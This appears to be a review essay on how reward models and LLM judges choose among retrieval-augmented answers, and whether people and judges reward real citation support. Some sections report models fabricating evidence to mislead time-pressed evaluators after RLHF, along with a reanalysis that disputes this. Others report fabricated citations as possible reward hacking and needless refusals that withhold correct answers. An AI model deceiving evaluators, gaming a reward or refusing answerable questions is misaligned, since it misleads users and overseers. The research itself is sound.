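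A good answer is harder to pick from a larger pool. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested language models as judges of research agents, which gather evidence over many steps. The judges were less accurate when they had to pick a verified response from among four to seven flawed alternatives than when they compared it with one flawed alternative at a time. Compounding errors would produce a drop like this. If its errors were independent, a judge that wins 90% of separate comparisons would beat four alternatives 66% of the time and seven alternatives 48% of the time. Every pool in this test contained a verified response, so the results show that rerankers can miss a good answer even when one is available.

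Generating more drafts would do no harm if the scorer were perfect. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is optimal for best-of-N selection. When a search fails, a correct ranking would have to place an honest abstention above a fluent guess. Even a perfect scorer would still return a guess if every draft were a guess.

After a failed search, some scorers might not favour the fluent draft, because they can't tell the drafts apart. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The judge used only about 20 different values on a scale from 0 to 100. At least two answers tied for the highest score on 99% of prompts, so the final choice was largely random.

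Across all answers, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but within a single prompt the correlation was only 0.27. About 74% of the variation in the judge's scores was between prompts, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. Selecting answers by these scores therefore achieved only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect selector would have. The scores partly tracked which prompts received good answers overall, but they were poor at identifying the best answer to a given prompt. Pairwise reward models have the reverse weakness.

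When Landesberg asked the same judge to compare two answers directly, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% of pairs, and the share of the possible improvement it achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Some of the pairs were easy ones that included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which raised the totals. A judge that scores answers one at a time might give four unsupported drafts the same low mark and pick one at random, while one that compares them directly would nearly always prefer one. Landesberg's prompts didn't include retrieved documents, so the experiment can't show whether the judge would prefer that draft for its fluency.

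## Does a reward model check an answer against its evidence?

A reranker has no support to reward when the search fails, but it can also go wrong after a good search if its score depends mostly on how the answer reads. One way to test for this is to keep the answer fixed and change the evidence shown with it. Menick and colleagues did this with human raters, using the reference answers from Natural Questions. Raters judged 83.5% of the answers plausible and supported when shown the passage that annotators had chosen. The share fell to 51.3% with the sentence closest in wording to the question and answer, 19.1% with the article's first sentence, and 3.5% with a random sentence from the article. A reward model that checks evidence should show a similar fall in its scores when given the same answers and evidence.

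### What the reward model receives

GopherCite's reward model received only the claim and its quotation, so its score couldn't reflect a contrary passage elsewhere on the page or a better source among the other nine pages. Menick and colleagues describe an answer that cites one study when several others have failed to replicate it. They suggest adding a second model that looks for quotations against the claim.

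A system limited to one quotation also cannot support some true answers. For example, it would have to quote every president's occupation to support the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher.

General-purpose reward models may receive no evidence. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes one that writes out its reasoning before choosing between two answers. Its input is the user's query and the two answers, and its instructions list criteria such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail. A model like this receives retrieved documents only if a developer puts them in the query. Even then, none of the listed criteria directly covers whether the documents support the answer.

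### Scoring solutions without the question

Evidence in a reward model's input doesn't necessarily affect the score. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined a similar problem in mathematics by deleting the question. They tested four open reward models, two from the Skywork-o1 family and two based on Llama 3.1, on problems ranging from school arithmetic (the GSM8K dataset) to olympiad questions. All four models estimate whether a solution is correct, whereas GopherCite's model mainly predicted which answer a rater would prefer.

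In the main experiment, a language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. The researchers scored every solution twice, before and after altering the reward model's input, and recorded the size of the change:

change = |r(x, y) − r(x′, y′)|

Here x is the question, y is the solution, and x′ and y′ are their altered versions. Of the three changes to the question, deleting it generally affected the scores least. Pairing the solution with a different question affected them more, and putting random numbers into the original question affected them most, especially on GSM8K. Cutting the solution's later steps also often changed the scores a lot, but removing all the reasoning and leaving only the final answer had the largest effect overall.

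The table shows how much these changes matter in best-of-N selection, where the reward model picks the solution it scores highest, here out of eight. It gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four datasets.

| Solution writer and reward model | No selection | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
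| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B (scores whole solutions) | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

In the Llama row, selection adds 10.4 points when the reward model sees the question and 7.4 when the question is deleted, so the model keeps about 71% of its usefulness without it. Xu and colleagues describe the loss as minor, but it is more than a quarter of the gain from selection. Selection adds so little in the Qwen rows that the differences there could easily be noise.

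The last column complicates the paper's conclusion that reward models make little use of the question. With the wrong question, the Llama reward model did no better than no selection at all, so it clearly does use the question when there is one. A missing question probably does less harm because a worked solution tends to repeat the numbers given in the question, and the model can still check whether each step follows from the one before. The scores seem to depend on whether the parts of the input are consistent with each other.

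None of this work involved retrieved documents, and the comparison with grounded question answering is imperfect because a reader can often find an arithmetic mistake from the solution alone, but needs the document to tell whether it supports an answer. If the pattern does carry over, a conflicting document would lower an answer's score much more than a missing one would. An invented answer that supplies its own names and dates is consistent with itself, as Gopher's account of the fictitious luge death was. The pattern could also help explain Sparrow's behaviour after poor searches, since a draft shown with an irrelevant passage visibly doesn't match it, while a draft from memory has no passage to match.

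### Why preference data may not teach the difference

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) offers a causal explanation of how a reward model comes to neglect its context. It separates two possible influences on a rater's choice. The contextual signal depends on the prompt and both answers, and measures how much better one answer meets the request. The artefact depends only on the two answers, and covers features such as length, bold text and stock opening phrases. If the longer answer wins in 80% of training pairs, a model can predict 80% of the labels by counting words, without using the prompt.

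Leaving out a constant and random error, their model of the rater's choice is:

P(first answer preferred) = sigmoid(w_S × S + w_A × A)

A reward model should learn a w_A of zero. But suppose S and A are always equal in the training data, because the answers that meet the request better are also better presented, and to the same degree. A model with w_S = 2 and w_A = 0 then makes the same predictions on that data as one with w_S = 0 and w_A = 2, so training does not favor the model that uses the prompt. Their predictions differ only on pairs where S and A differ, such as a plain answer with a good source against a polished answer with none.

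Liu and colleagues use the extreme case of a perfect correlation to prove that preference data can't always separate the two explanations. In real data the correlation is weaker, and some pairs do distinguish them. Ordinary preference data also gives the model no training on answers that don't belong with their prompts, because both answers in a pair were written for the same prompt and are usually on topic.

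*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that, because of a programming mistake, the released code for an earlier method stored each preferred answer as a plain string and each rejected one as a list. A model could identify the preferred answer from that difference alone, without assessing what either answer said. Accuracy on held-out pairs fell from about 98% to about 59% after the correction, no better than the reward model the method was meant to improve. Testing on held-out data hadn't exposed the mistake because the test pairs had the same formatting difference as the training pairs.

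*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour text written by the language model they were built from, even after allowing for differences in training data, so not all preferences come from the labels. The bias matters little when one model writes every candidate, but it could affect which answer is chosen when a system pools drafts from several models.

### Training on answers to other questions

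As a remedy, Liu and colleagues add pairs in which the prompt determines the label. For each prompt, they take its own two answers and borrow two from each of two other randomly chosen prompts. These six answers make 15 possible pairs, 14 of them new. Eight of the new pairs contain one of the prompt's own answers and one borrowed answer, and the prompt's own answer always wins. The other six contain two borrowed answers and are labeled as ties.

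Suppose preferred answers in the original data often use bold text. In the new pairs, borrowed answers with bold text lose to answers that belong to the prompt, and they tie with borrowed answers that have no bold text. A model that gives credit for bold text will get many of these labels wrong, so training reduces that credit. The developers don't have to identify the artefact in advance, which is an advantage over methods that correct only for length.

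Many of the new pairs were too easy to be useful, so the team ran the original reward model on a random half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This expanded the training set from about 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. On RewardBench, a collection of test pairs for reward models, average accuracy rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. Accuracy on the difficult chat questions rose from 51.54% to 65.57%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. When each reward model chose the best of 64 answers, the new model's choices averaged 1,770 characters, compared with 2,992 for the original's. Their length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 62.82%, up from 40.52%.

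The team also planted an artefact in the training data by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred answers. They trained both kinds of reward model on this data, then added the phrase to new candidates at random. The model trained with borrowed answers picked candidates with the phrase less often than the other model did.

These gains show that a reward model can learn to rely more on the prompt, but not that it can learn to check support. An answer borrowed from another prompt is usually about something else, so a model can reject it by topic. The labelling rule also treats the original rejected answer as acceptable and ranks it above any borrowed one, so a fluent, unsupported answer to the right question would be preferred to every borrowed answer. For grounded question answering, a closer equivalent would keep the question and answer fixed and borrow the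 document, as GopherCite's constructed FEVER pairs did with their fake quotations. Random sentences are also easy to reject by topic, so the hardest and most useful pairs would borrow a passage on the same subject that doesn't settle the question.

A more recent method has the same limitation. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer alone. They then used the reconstruction error while training the reward model, to favour answers from which the prompt is easy to recover. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.22% to 86.83%. The network picked an original answer over a rewrite that changed only its style up to 87.7% of the time, but it picked the answer raters preferred over the one they rejected only about half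 the time. Being able to recover the prompt from an answer is evidence that the answer is on topic, but an unsupported answer can be as on topic as a supported one.

The method also had trouble with refusals. A safe refusal can look off-topic compared with an answer that complies with a harmful request, so Lu and colleagues turned the adjustment off when the preferred answer's error exceeded the rejected answer's by too much. Without a similar exception, an abstention such as "I could not find this" would probably be penalized too, because it contains almost nothing that helps reconstruct the question.

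### Changing the context

To test a reranker directly, one would remove or replace the retrieved passages and measure how much the reward model's score changes. Franzone and colleagues built legal questions with and without the supporting passage, which would suit this test, but they report results on these versions for the models that write the answers, not for reward models. Those models correctly abstained on 95.0% of questions when the replacement passages were random, and on 81.9% across all the unanswerable versions. A test that used random passages would therefore probably also overstate how well a reward model checks evidence.

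Removal tests in other fields give mixed results. *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* (2025) tested a model that checks AI-written radiology reports by deleting background sections from its input, one at a time. Deleting the description of the scanning technique lowered performance the most, but the larger model's chance of ranking a correct sentence above a faulty one fell only from 84.1% to 82.3%. This small drop doesn't necessarily mean the model failed to use the background, which may not settle many of the report's claims. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), language models judging safety did better on one dataset when they had information explaining the user's request, but not significantly better on another. Irrelevant context had little effect on most of the models.

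The strongest evidence that some newer models do use what they are given comes from Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*. They asked 13 language models to grade answers against a supplied reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. The judges' job was still to mark an answer correct if it matched the reference. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the researchers replaced each reference with a random answer of the same type, with these results:

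| Judge | Accuracy with original reference | Accuracy with swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Half of the answers in each test matched the reference and half didn't. A judge that relied only on its own knowledge would get every case wrong, because it would accept the true answer and reject the one that matched the swapped reference. A judge that accepted an answer only when the reference and its own knowledge agreed would reject everything and score 50%. GPT-4o scored close to 50%, and Lee and colleagues found that the most severe errors across judges were rejections of answers that matched the swapped reference. Accuracy barely dropped when the swapped reference agreed with what a judge already believed.

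Some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family, but training a model to reason before answering seems to have helped, judging by the two versions of Qwen. Prompting for reasoning was less reliable. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step reduced its loss of accuracy from 27.1 points to 15.7 on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure entities, but increased it from 48.7 to 66.2 on SciQ. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that all the judges showed substantial drops.

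These references were short answers that the judge was told to treat as correct. A retrieved page is longer, may be wrong, and may address only part of the question, so a judge must be able to follow a reference to check evidence, but that ability is not enough. Failure to follow the evidence would matter most for recent events, where a judge relying on old training data could reject an answer that the page supports. But the judges followed the reference more closely on questions whose answers change quickly, presumably because they were less confident about those answers.

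Judges can also fail to apply the criterion they are given. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B as a judge of medical conversations. For each conversation, another model wrote one response meant to satisfy a grading criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge gave the expected opposite verdicts in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When the researchers kept the response and reversed the criterion, the verdict changed only 16.8% or 32.2% of the time, depending on which model had written the response. Some of the responses may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended, and a 7-billion-parameter model is weak by current standards. Still, adding "the evidence must support every claim" to a judge's instructions may have little effect on a model like this.

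Length also makes it hard to show a reranker everything the search found. GopherCite's generator could take in 4,096 tokens (word fragments) at once, so ten pages, each cut to that length, would total about 40,000. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models that compare pairs of answers to questions about a supplied text and write out their judgements. With texts under 1,000 tokens, the best model was almost always right when the question concerned a single document. At 4,000 tokens, every model in this first experiment was right less than 50% of the time.

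Part of that drop is unrelated to evidence, because guessing would give 50% and scores far below that mean many outputs weren't in the required format. On a broader set of tasks, Llama-3.3-70B chose correctly 74.9% of the time at 4,000 tokens but only 32.8% at 32,000. Tang and colleagues also found that the models sometimes judged answers without using the text, or gave explanations that contradicted their verdicts. They found that the models' attention, the mechanism that relates different parts of the input, failed to link the answers to the relevant passages.

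Tang and colleagues first cut each long text down to its relevant passages and had a strong model judge the answers from those. They then trained the reward model to reach the same judgement from the full text. Together with further training on consistent explanations, this raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 38.4% to 62.1% on texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Reward models that output only a number, as GopherCite's did, gained only about two points from similar data, which the team attributes partly to these models already being highly accurate.

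## Do people reward support, or the look of it?

A reward model trained on human choices has to learn something about support only if support influences those choices. If people choose answers that merely look well sourced, the model can predict many of their choices by counting citations.

### Missing evidence and wrong evidence

An answer can lack support because it cites nothing, like Sparrow's replies from memory, or because its citations don't back up its claims, like the quotation GopherCite gave for "Castleford". A reranker that rewards visible citations would score a reply from memory lower, but it could still pick an answer with an irrelevant quotation.

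Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, measured the two problems separately. Citation recall, the share of an answer's statements that its citations fully support, falls when evidence is missing. Citation precision, the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to, falls when the evidence is wrong. For example, if an answer makes three statements and attaches three citations to the first, two of which support it, and none to the others, its recall is one in three and its precision is two in three.

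The study had 34 people rate answers from four search engines of early 2023: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence, a measure called citation precision. The raters also scored how helpful and informative each answer seemed, and this perceived usefulness had a correlation of −0.96 with citation precision. A correlation that strong would be surprising among individual ratings, so it was probably calculated from the four engines' averages, which would mean it has only four data points.

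The raters may have preferred answers that stuck to the point, so the result doesn't show that people like inaccurate citations. Liu, Zhang and Liang suggest that some engines copied or closely paraphrased the pages they cited. Copied text usually matches its source, which raises precision, but it often strays from the question, which makes the answer less useful.

### What search users voted for

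Votes between pairs of answers are closer to what a reward model learns from. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected such votes from the public by adding a search tab to Chatbot Arena. Users asked a question, read answers from two unnamed models and could vote for the one they preferred. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, 11,650 users in 136 countries held 24,069 conversations with 13 models and cast 12,652 votes. Only 19.3% of the prompts asked for a simple fact, while others asked for analysis, recommendations or a synthesis of several sources.

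To find out which features went with winning, the team used the same kind of formula that trains a reward model:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength of A's model − strength of B's model + β × d)

Here d is the normalised difference between the two answers on a feature, and β is that feature's weight. Longer answers won more often (β = 0.334), and so did answers with more citations (β = 0.209).

The team then examined whether the citations supported the claims they were attached to. For about 800 conversations, a language model split the answers into claims and labelled the web page cited for each claim as supporting it, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The coefficient was 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and 0.27 for the number of irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

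When two models are equally strong, a one-unit lead in supporting citations raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. A one-unit lead in irrelevant citations also raises it to about 57%. If one answer led by a unit in supporting citations and its rival led by a unit in irrelevant ones, the first would win only 50.5% of the time. A reward model trained on votes like these would gain almost nothing by checking whether the cited pages support the answer.

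However, the two coefficients are less comparable than they appear, because they apply to normalised units rather than single citations. If the number of irrelevant citations varies less between answers than the number of supporting ones, a unit contains fewer irrelevant citations, and each one has a larger effect than a supporting citation. Longer answers also have room for more citations of both kinds, so a preference for length could explain some of the effect. There may have been too few contradicting citations to measure their effect.

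Users would often have had to open the cited page and read it carefully to notice that a citation was irrelevant. In the examples the team read, models had invented a connection to the page, cited something on a related subject, or drawn an inference that went slightly beyond the source.

Three experts who judged 100 of the comparisons agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% expected by chance, so users weren't voting at random. They also didn't reward every sign of research. Citing Wikipedia was associated with slightly fewer wins (−0.071), perhaps because its articles are often too broad or too old for the question. Reasoning models generally won more often, even though they cited fewer sources than comparable models without reasoning. Miroyan and colleagues stress that all these results are correlations.

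### Trials with false references

Two experiments randomly assigned citations to answers to measure the citations' effect. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, recruited 4,927 people representative of US adults and showed them answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Some participants saw the answers without reference links, while others saw them with links that were sometimes valid and sometimes broken or made up.

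References raised people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and it made no difference whether the references were valid. When the nine questions were analysed separately, the effect was significant for only three. Coloured highlighting that showed the model's confidence in each passage reduced trust, even when it marked high-confidence passages as well as low-confidence ones. If raters react in the same way, training on their choices would favour answers that display sources and leave out signs of uncertainty.

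In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to search results relevant to the answer, while others saw links taken at random from other people's questions.

Relevant citations raised trust by 0.394 points compared with no citations. Random citations scored 0.268 points lower than relevant ones, which is still 0.126 above no citations. Both estimates have a standard error of about 0.09, so it is uncertain whether random citations raised trust. The analysis also treated about 3,000 ratings from 303 people as independent, which makes the results look more precise than they are. Unlike the participants in Li and Aral's experiment, these people reacted to the quality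 of the citations, perhaps because a random link is easier to recognise as wrong than an invented reference on the right subject.

Participants moved the mouse over a citation, which displayed its web address, for only 9.8% of the answers that had citations. When they did this for a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than people trusted answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73, a difference well within chance). People who check may be more sceptical to begin with, so the checking itself may not have lowered their trust.

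Participants in this trial trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. This seems to conflict with the Search Arena votes, but each participant saw answers with a fixed number of citations and never compared two side by side. People notice and reward a difference in number much more easily when they see both answers together.

### Researchers comparing scientific answers

We might expect specialists to look harder at sources. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, where 102 researchers chose between AI answers to scientific questions, and 169 from ResearchQA, a smaller dataset with 31 PhD-level annotators. Annotators in both datasets had access to the cited sources.

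The analysis separates the number of citations from their diversity, measured as the entropy −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four papers once each scores 2. An answer that cites one paper three times and another once also has four citations but scores 0.81. The regression includes length and the amount of content not found in the rival answer, so the effects of citations are less likely to be due to length.

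The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation.

| Feature | Researchers, SciArena | Researchers, ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Mismatched references | not measured | −10.1 |
| Length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |

Researchers preferred answers that drew on more varied sources but had fewer citations overall. They also penalised mismatched references, where a citation number in the text had no entry in the reference list or an entry had no matching number in the text. An annotator can find these mismatches without opening any of the papers, and a list without mismatches can still consist of papers that don't support the claims. The penalty is therefore evidence that the researchers paid attention to citations, but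 not that they checked support.

Hou and colleagues had four language models judge the same pairs: Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Skywork-Critic, which is a trained reward model. They asked the judges to consider the appropriate use of citations, but gave them only the question and the two answers. On SciArena, all four favoured diverse citations more strongly than the researchers did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. A one-standard-deviation lead in the number of citations reduced preference for an answer by 12.8 points with Skywork and 2.1 with Llama, and had no significant effect with the other two. On ResearchQA, none of the judges showed the researchers' strong dislike of mismatched references.

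In another test, the team damaged the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair but not its text. Scrambling the words in the titles or changing the publication years lowered the judges' preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the web addresses, so that titles led to the wrong pages, lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was significant for only two judges. Yet the wrong addresses would most hinder a reader trying to check a claim. The judges therefore reacted to how the references looked, but hardly at all to whether they led to the evidence.

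### Why the two sets of votes differ

Search Arena's users preferred answers with more citations, while the researchers preferred fewer. The obvious explanation is expertise, since researchers write reference lists themselves and may see a string of citations after a simple sentence as padding. They could also consult the sources, but the published analysis doesn't record how often anyone opened a paper.

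The findings may conflict partly because the studies counted different things. Hou and colleagues held diversity fixed, so an extra citation in their analysis tends to be a repeated one. Search Arena didn't separate number from diversity, so its estimate for the number of citations includes the effect of the variety that usually comes with more of them. An answer that led by one standard deviation in both number and diversity would gain about five points with ResearchQA's annotators but still lose nearly two with SciArena's researchers, so the choice of measure can't explain the whole conflict.

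The number of citations may also have meant different things in SciArena and Search Arena. In SciArena, both models wrote from the same retrieved documents, so an answer with more citations wasn't based on more research. In Search Arena, models that took in more search results tended to cite more. One version of Perplexity's Sonar Pro model won 63.9% of the time with a large search context and 57.6% with a medium one. Search Arena users may therefore have been rewarding better research rather than the number of citations.

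How much people want a citation also depends on the subject. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, asked 402 people which of two Wikipedia sentences needed a citation more. People chose medical statements more often than sentences from each of seven other categories, and 75.9% of the time when the other sentence was vaguely worded. Eleven language models made the same choice as people only 50% to 63% of the time. Preferences for citations could therefore differ between a dataset full of health questions and one full of travel tips.

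These data aren't enough to determine which of these explanations matters most. Hou and colleagues had expert votes but no labels for whether each citation supported its claim. Miroyan and colleagues had such labels, generated by a language model, but their votes came from the public. Researchers, too, might give irrelevant papers as much credit as relevant ones, as long as there aren't too many irrelevant ones. Hou and colleagues also point out that many projects let annotators decide what makes a good answer. GopherCite is an exception among the datasets discussed here, because its instructions put support ahead of style.

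### Evidence that convinces without being right

People who try to check evidence can still accept the wrong answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens. Each question had two possible answers, and the model argued for the one it had chosen. The evaluators could consult the passage and earned more for correct judgements.

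The team compared the model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to write answers that a reward model scores highly. With a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, evaluators approved more answers after RLHF, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. With a reward model built for this task, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

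Both versions of the model made up evidence. This evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant before training and more convincing afterwards. In one case, an evaluator cited the trained model's fabricated statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model also picked out real sentences from the passage that seemed to favour the wrong answer. Even a careful evaluator would struggle to dismiss these sentences in three minutes.

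A later reanalysis casts serious doubt on the claim that ordinary training produced this change. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that major bugs in the original code made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute the general argument that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

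The bugs concern how the model came to write its arguments, so the evaluators' judgements are still evidence about people. Even before RLHF, evaluators accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Preference labels collected under similar time pressure would contain many such mistakes, and a reward model trained on those labels would learn the mistakes too.

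### A scorer that counts citations

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asks whether post-training encourages models to invent references, the extreme case of evidence that doesn't support an answer. Post-training is all the training that turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. For example, a model rewarded for citing sources could make them up.

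The main analysis used 12 saved versions of open-weight models, covering four stages of training in three model families. Each answered 900 questions on US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third of the questions were about well-known works, a third were about real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation. The models couldn't search, so they had to cite from memory. The study used databases and a language model with web access to check whether the cited works existed.

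Under a neutral prompt, 9.0% of base models' answers contained a fabricated citation, compared with 34.2% for post-trained models. Asking for at least two citations lowered the first figure to 0.8% and raised the second to 73.7%. The gap between the two changes is the study's main result:

(73.7 − 34.2) − (0.8 − 9.0) ≈ 47.8 percentage points, before rounding

Length doesn't explain the increase. When prompted for a long answer with no mention of sources, post-trained models fabricated citations about 28 points less often than when prompted for citations. Base models often ignored the request for citations and cited nothing, so the fall in their fabrication rate doesn't show that they were honest. Adding three more models to the analysis shrank the gap to 41.5 points, mainly because one added base model, Qwen2.5-72B, responded to the request much as post-trained models did.

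The exact rates are uncertain as well. The checking process flagged about 78% of the citations that Naboulsi had labelled by hand as fabricated, and about 22% of the citations it flagged were flagged wrongly. No second person checked the labels.

Naboulsi also built a simple scorer to see what a careless judge would reward. It used four surface features: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the author names and publication venues looked. It had no information about whether the cited works existed. Trained on answers from one group of models and tested on answers from another, it scored the post-trained model's answer above the base model's 86% of the time.

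The number of citations drove most of this preference. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, the rate fell to 52%, and 856 of the 904 pairs were ties. Naboulsi concludes that a plausible format adds almost nothing. That may go too far, because the base model in these pairs cited something in only about 5% of its answers. Most of the equal pairs presumably had no citations in either answer, so the scorer had no format to assess. The scorer also didn't learn from human votes, so it shows what counting citations would favour but doesn't measure how much people count them.

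One of the study's predictions failed. Before collecting any answers, Naboulsi registered a prediction that post-training would increase fabrication most for obscure works, where a real citation exists but the model is unlikely to remember it. Fabrication on those questions rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the final stage, but the rise was no steeper than for well-known works. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size with 12 models, but an 83% chance with 15, and the 15-model estimate showed a slightly smaller increase for obscure works than for well-known ones.

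Naboulsi's verdict on whether reward hacking explains invented references is "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models may instead invent references because they have learned to follow instructions and the prompt asks for references. The timing gives some support to this second explanation. Most of the increase in invented references had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and before the stages that train it on preferences or rewards. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the reward during training and measure whether fabrication changes.

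## When is an answer without evidence the better choice?

Whether a reranker is wrong to pick an unsupported answer depends on the alternatives. A reply to "How are you?" doesn't need a source. If a user asks for the capital of Australia and the search fails, "Canberra" is more useful than "I could not find this". But a system that accepts "Canberra" without a source can also accept an invented account of a death at the Olympics.

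### What models get right without documents

Language models can recall many facts without searching. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) asked four commercial models 783 questions, most recently in August 2026, about facts that predate the end of their training data. With search turned off, GPT-5 answered 75.5% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 73.1%. Search raised these figures to 90.7% and 86.8%. If search had failed on every question and GPT-5 had abstained each time, it would have withheld a correct answer to about three in four questions.

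Strong models sometimes gain very little from sources. In a nuclear fusion research test in *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 63.2 from memory and at most 64.5 with retrieved literature. With retrieval, the smaller Gemma 4's score rose from 34.7 to 49.4.

Memory helps much less on other questions. Kale also asked 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' training, and every answer the models gave without searching was wrong. In *From Crawled to Published* (2025), GPT-5 mini using only its memory recovered most of the full system's correct answers on KILT, a set of tasks based on Wikipedia, but almost none on LOONG, which includes questions about financial figures.

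Irrelevant documents can make a model less accurate than having no documents at all. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave the small model Qwen-2.5-7B ten irrelevant passages chosen to resemble the question. It answered 11% of questions correctly, compared with about 40% when it had no documents. It also refused to answer 35.5% of the questions it could normally answer from memory.

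Their remedy resembles Sparrow's fallback to drafts written without search, but it first checks whether the model's memory is reliable by measuring how consistently it answers without documents. The system abstains only if neither memory nor the documents seem dependable. For the model without special training, this cut needless refusals from 77.0% with a simple confidence threshold to 28.2%. The share of questions it either answered correctly or rightly refused rose from 43.7% to 52.3%.

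### Accuracy when the documents fall short

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definitive answer. The leading models of 2024 still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient, so always abstaining in such cases would discard many correct answers.

Recall probably explains most of these successes. But a guess on a yes/no question has a 50% chance of being right, and some contexts supply part of the answer. One question was who first voiced the character whose series includes the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The retrieved text identified the game and named Walt Disney as a voice of Mickey Mouse. The model still had to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series.

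Newer models did much worse on a test that made recall nearly impossible. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) wrote 300 questions about *Minecraft* features that the video game's wiki documented only after March 2025. Without documents, the most accurate of 27 models scored 19.8%, a score the researchers attribute to correct guesses from the game's older rules.

On average, the models abstained on only 17.1% of these questions. Giving them five passages from an older copy of the wiki raised this to 56.4%. Joren and colleagues found the opposite effect, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstaining on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Some of that fall is desirable because many of the documents contained the answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that search makes models worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions.

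The kind of passage retrieved may explain part of the conflict. When a question concerned copper horse armour, the old wiki pages listed leather, iron, gold and diamond armour, so it was easy to notice that copper was missing. A page that only shares the question's subject doesn't make the missing information as clear. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* found that negative evidence in the search results improves abstention.

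### What needless abstention costs

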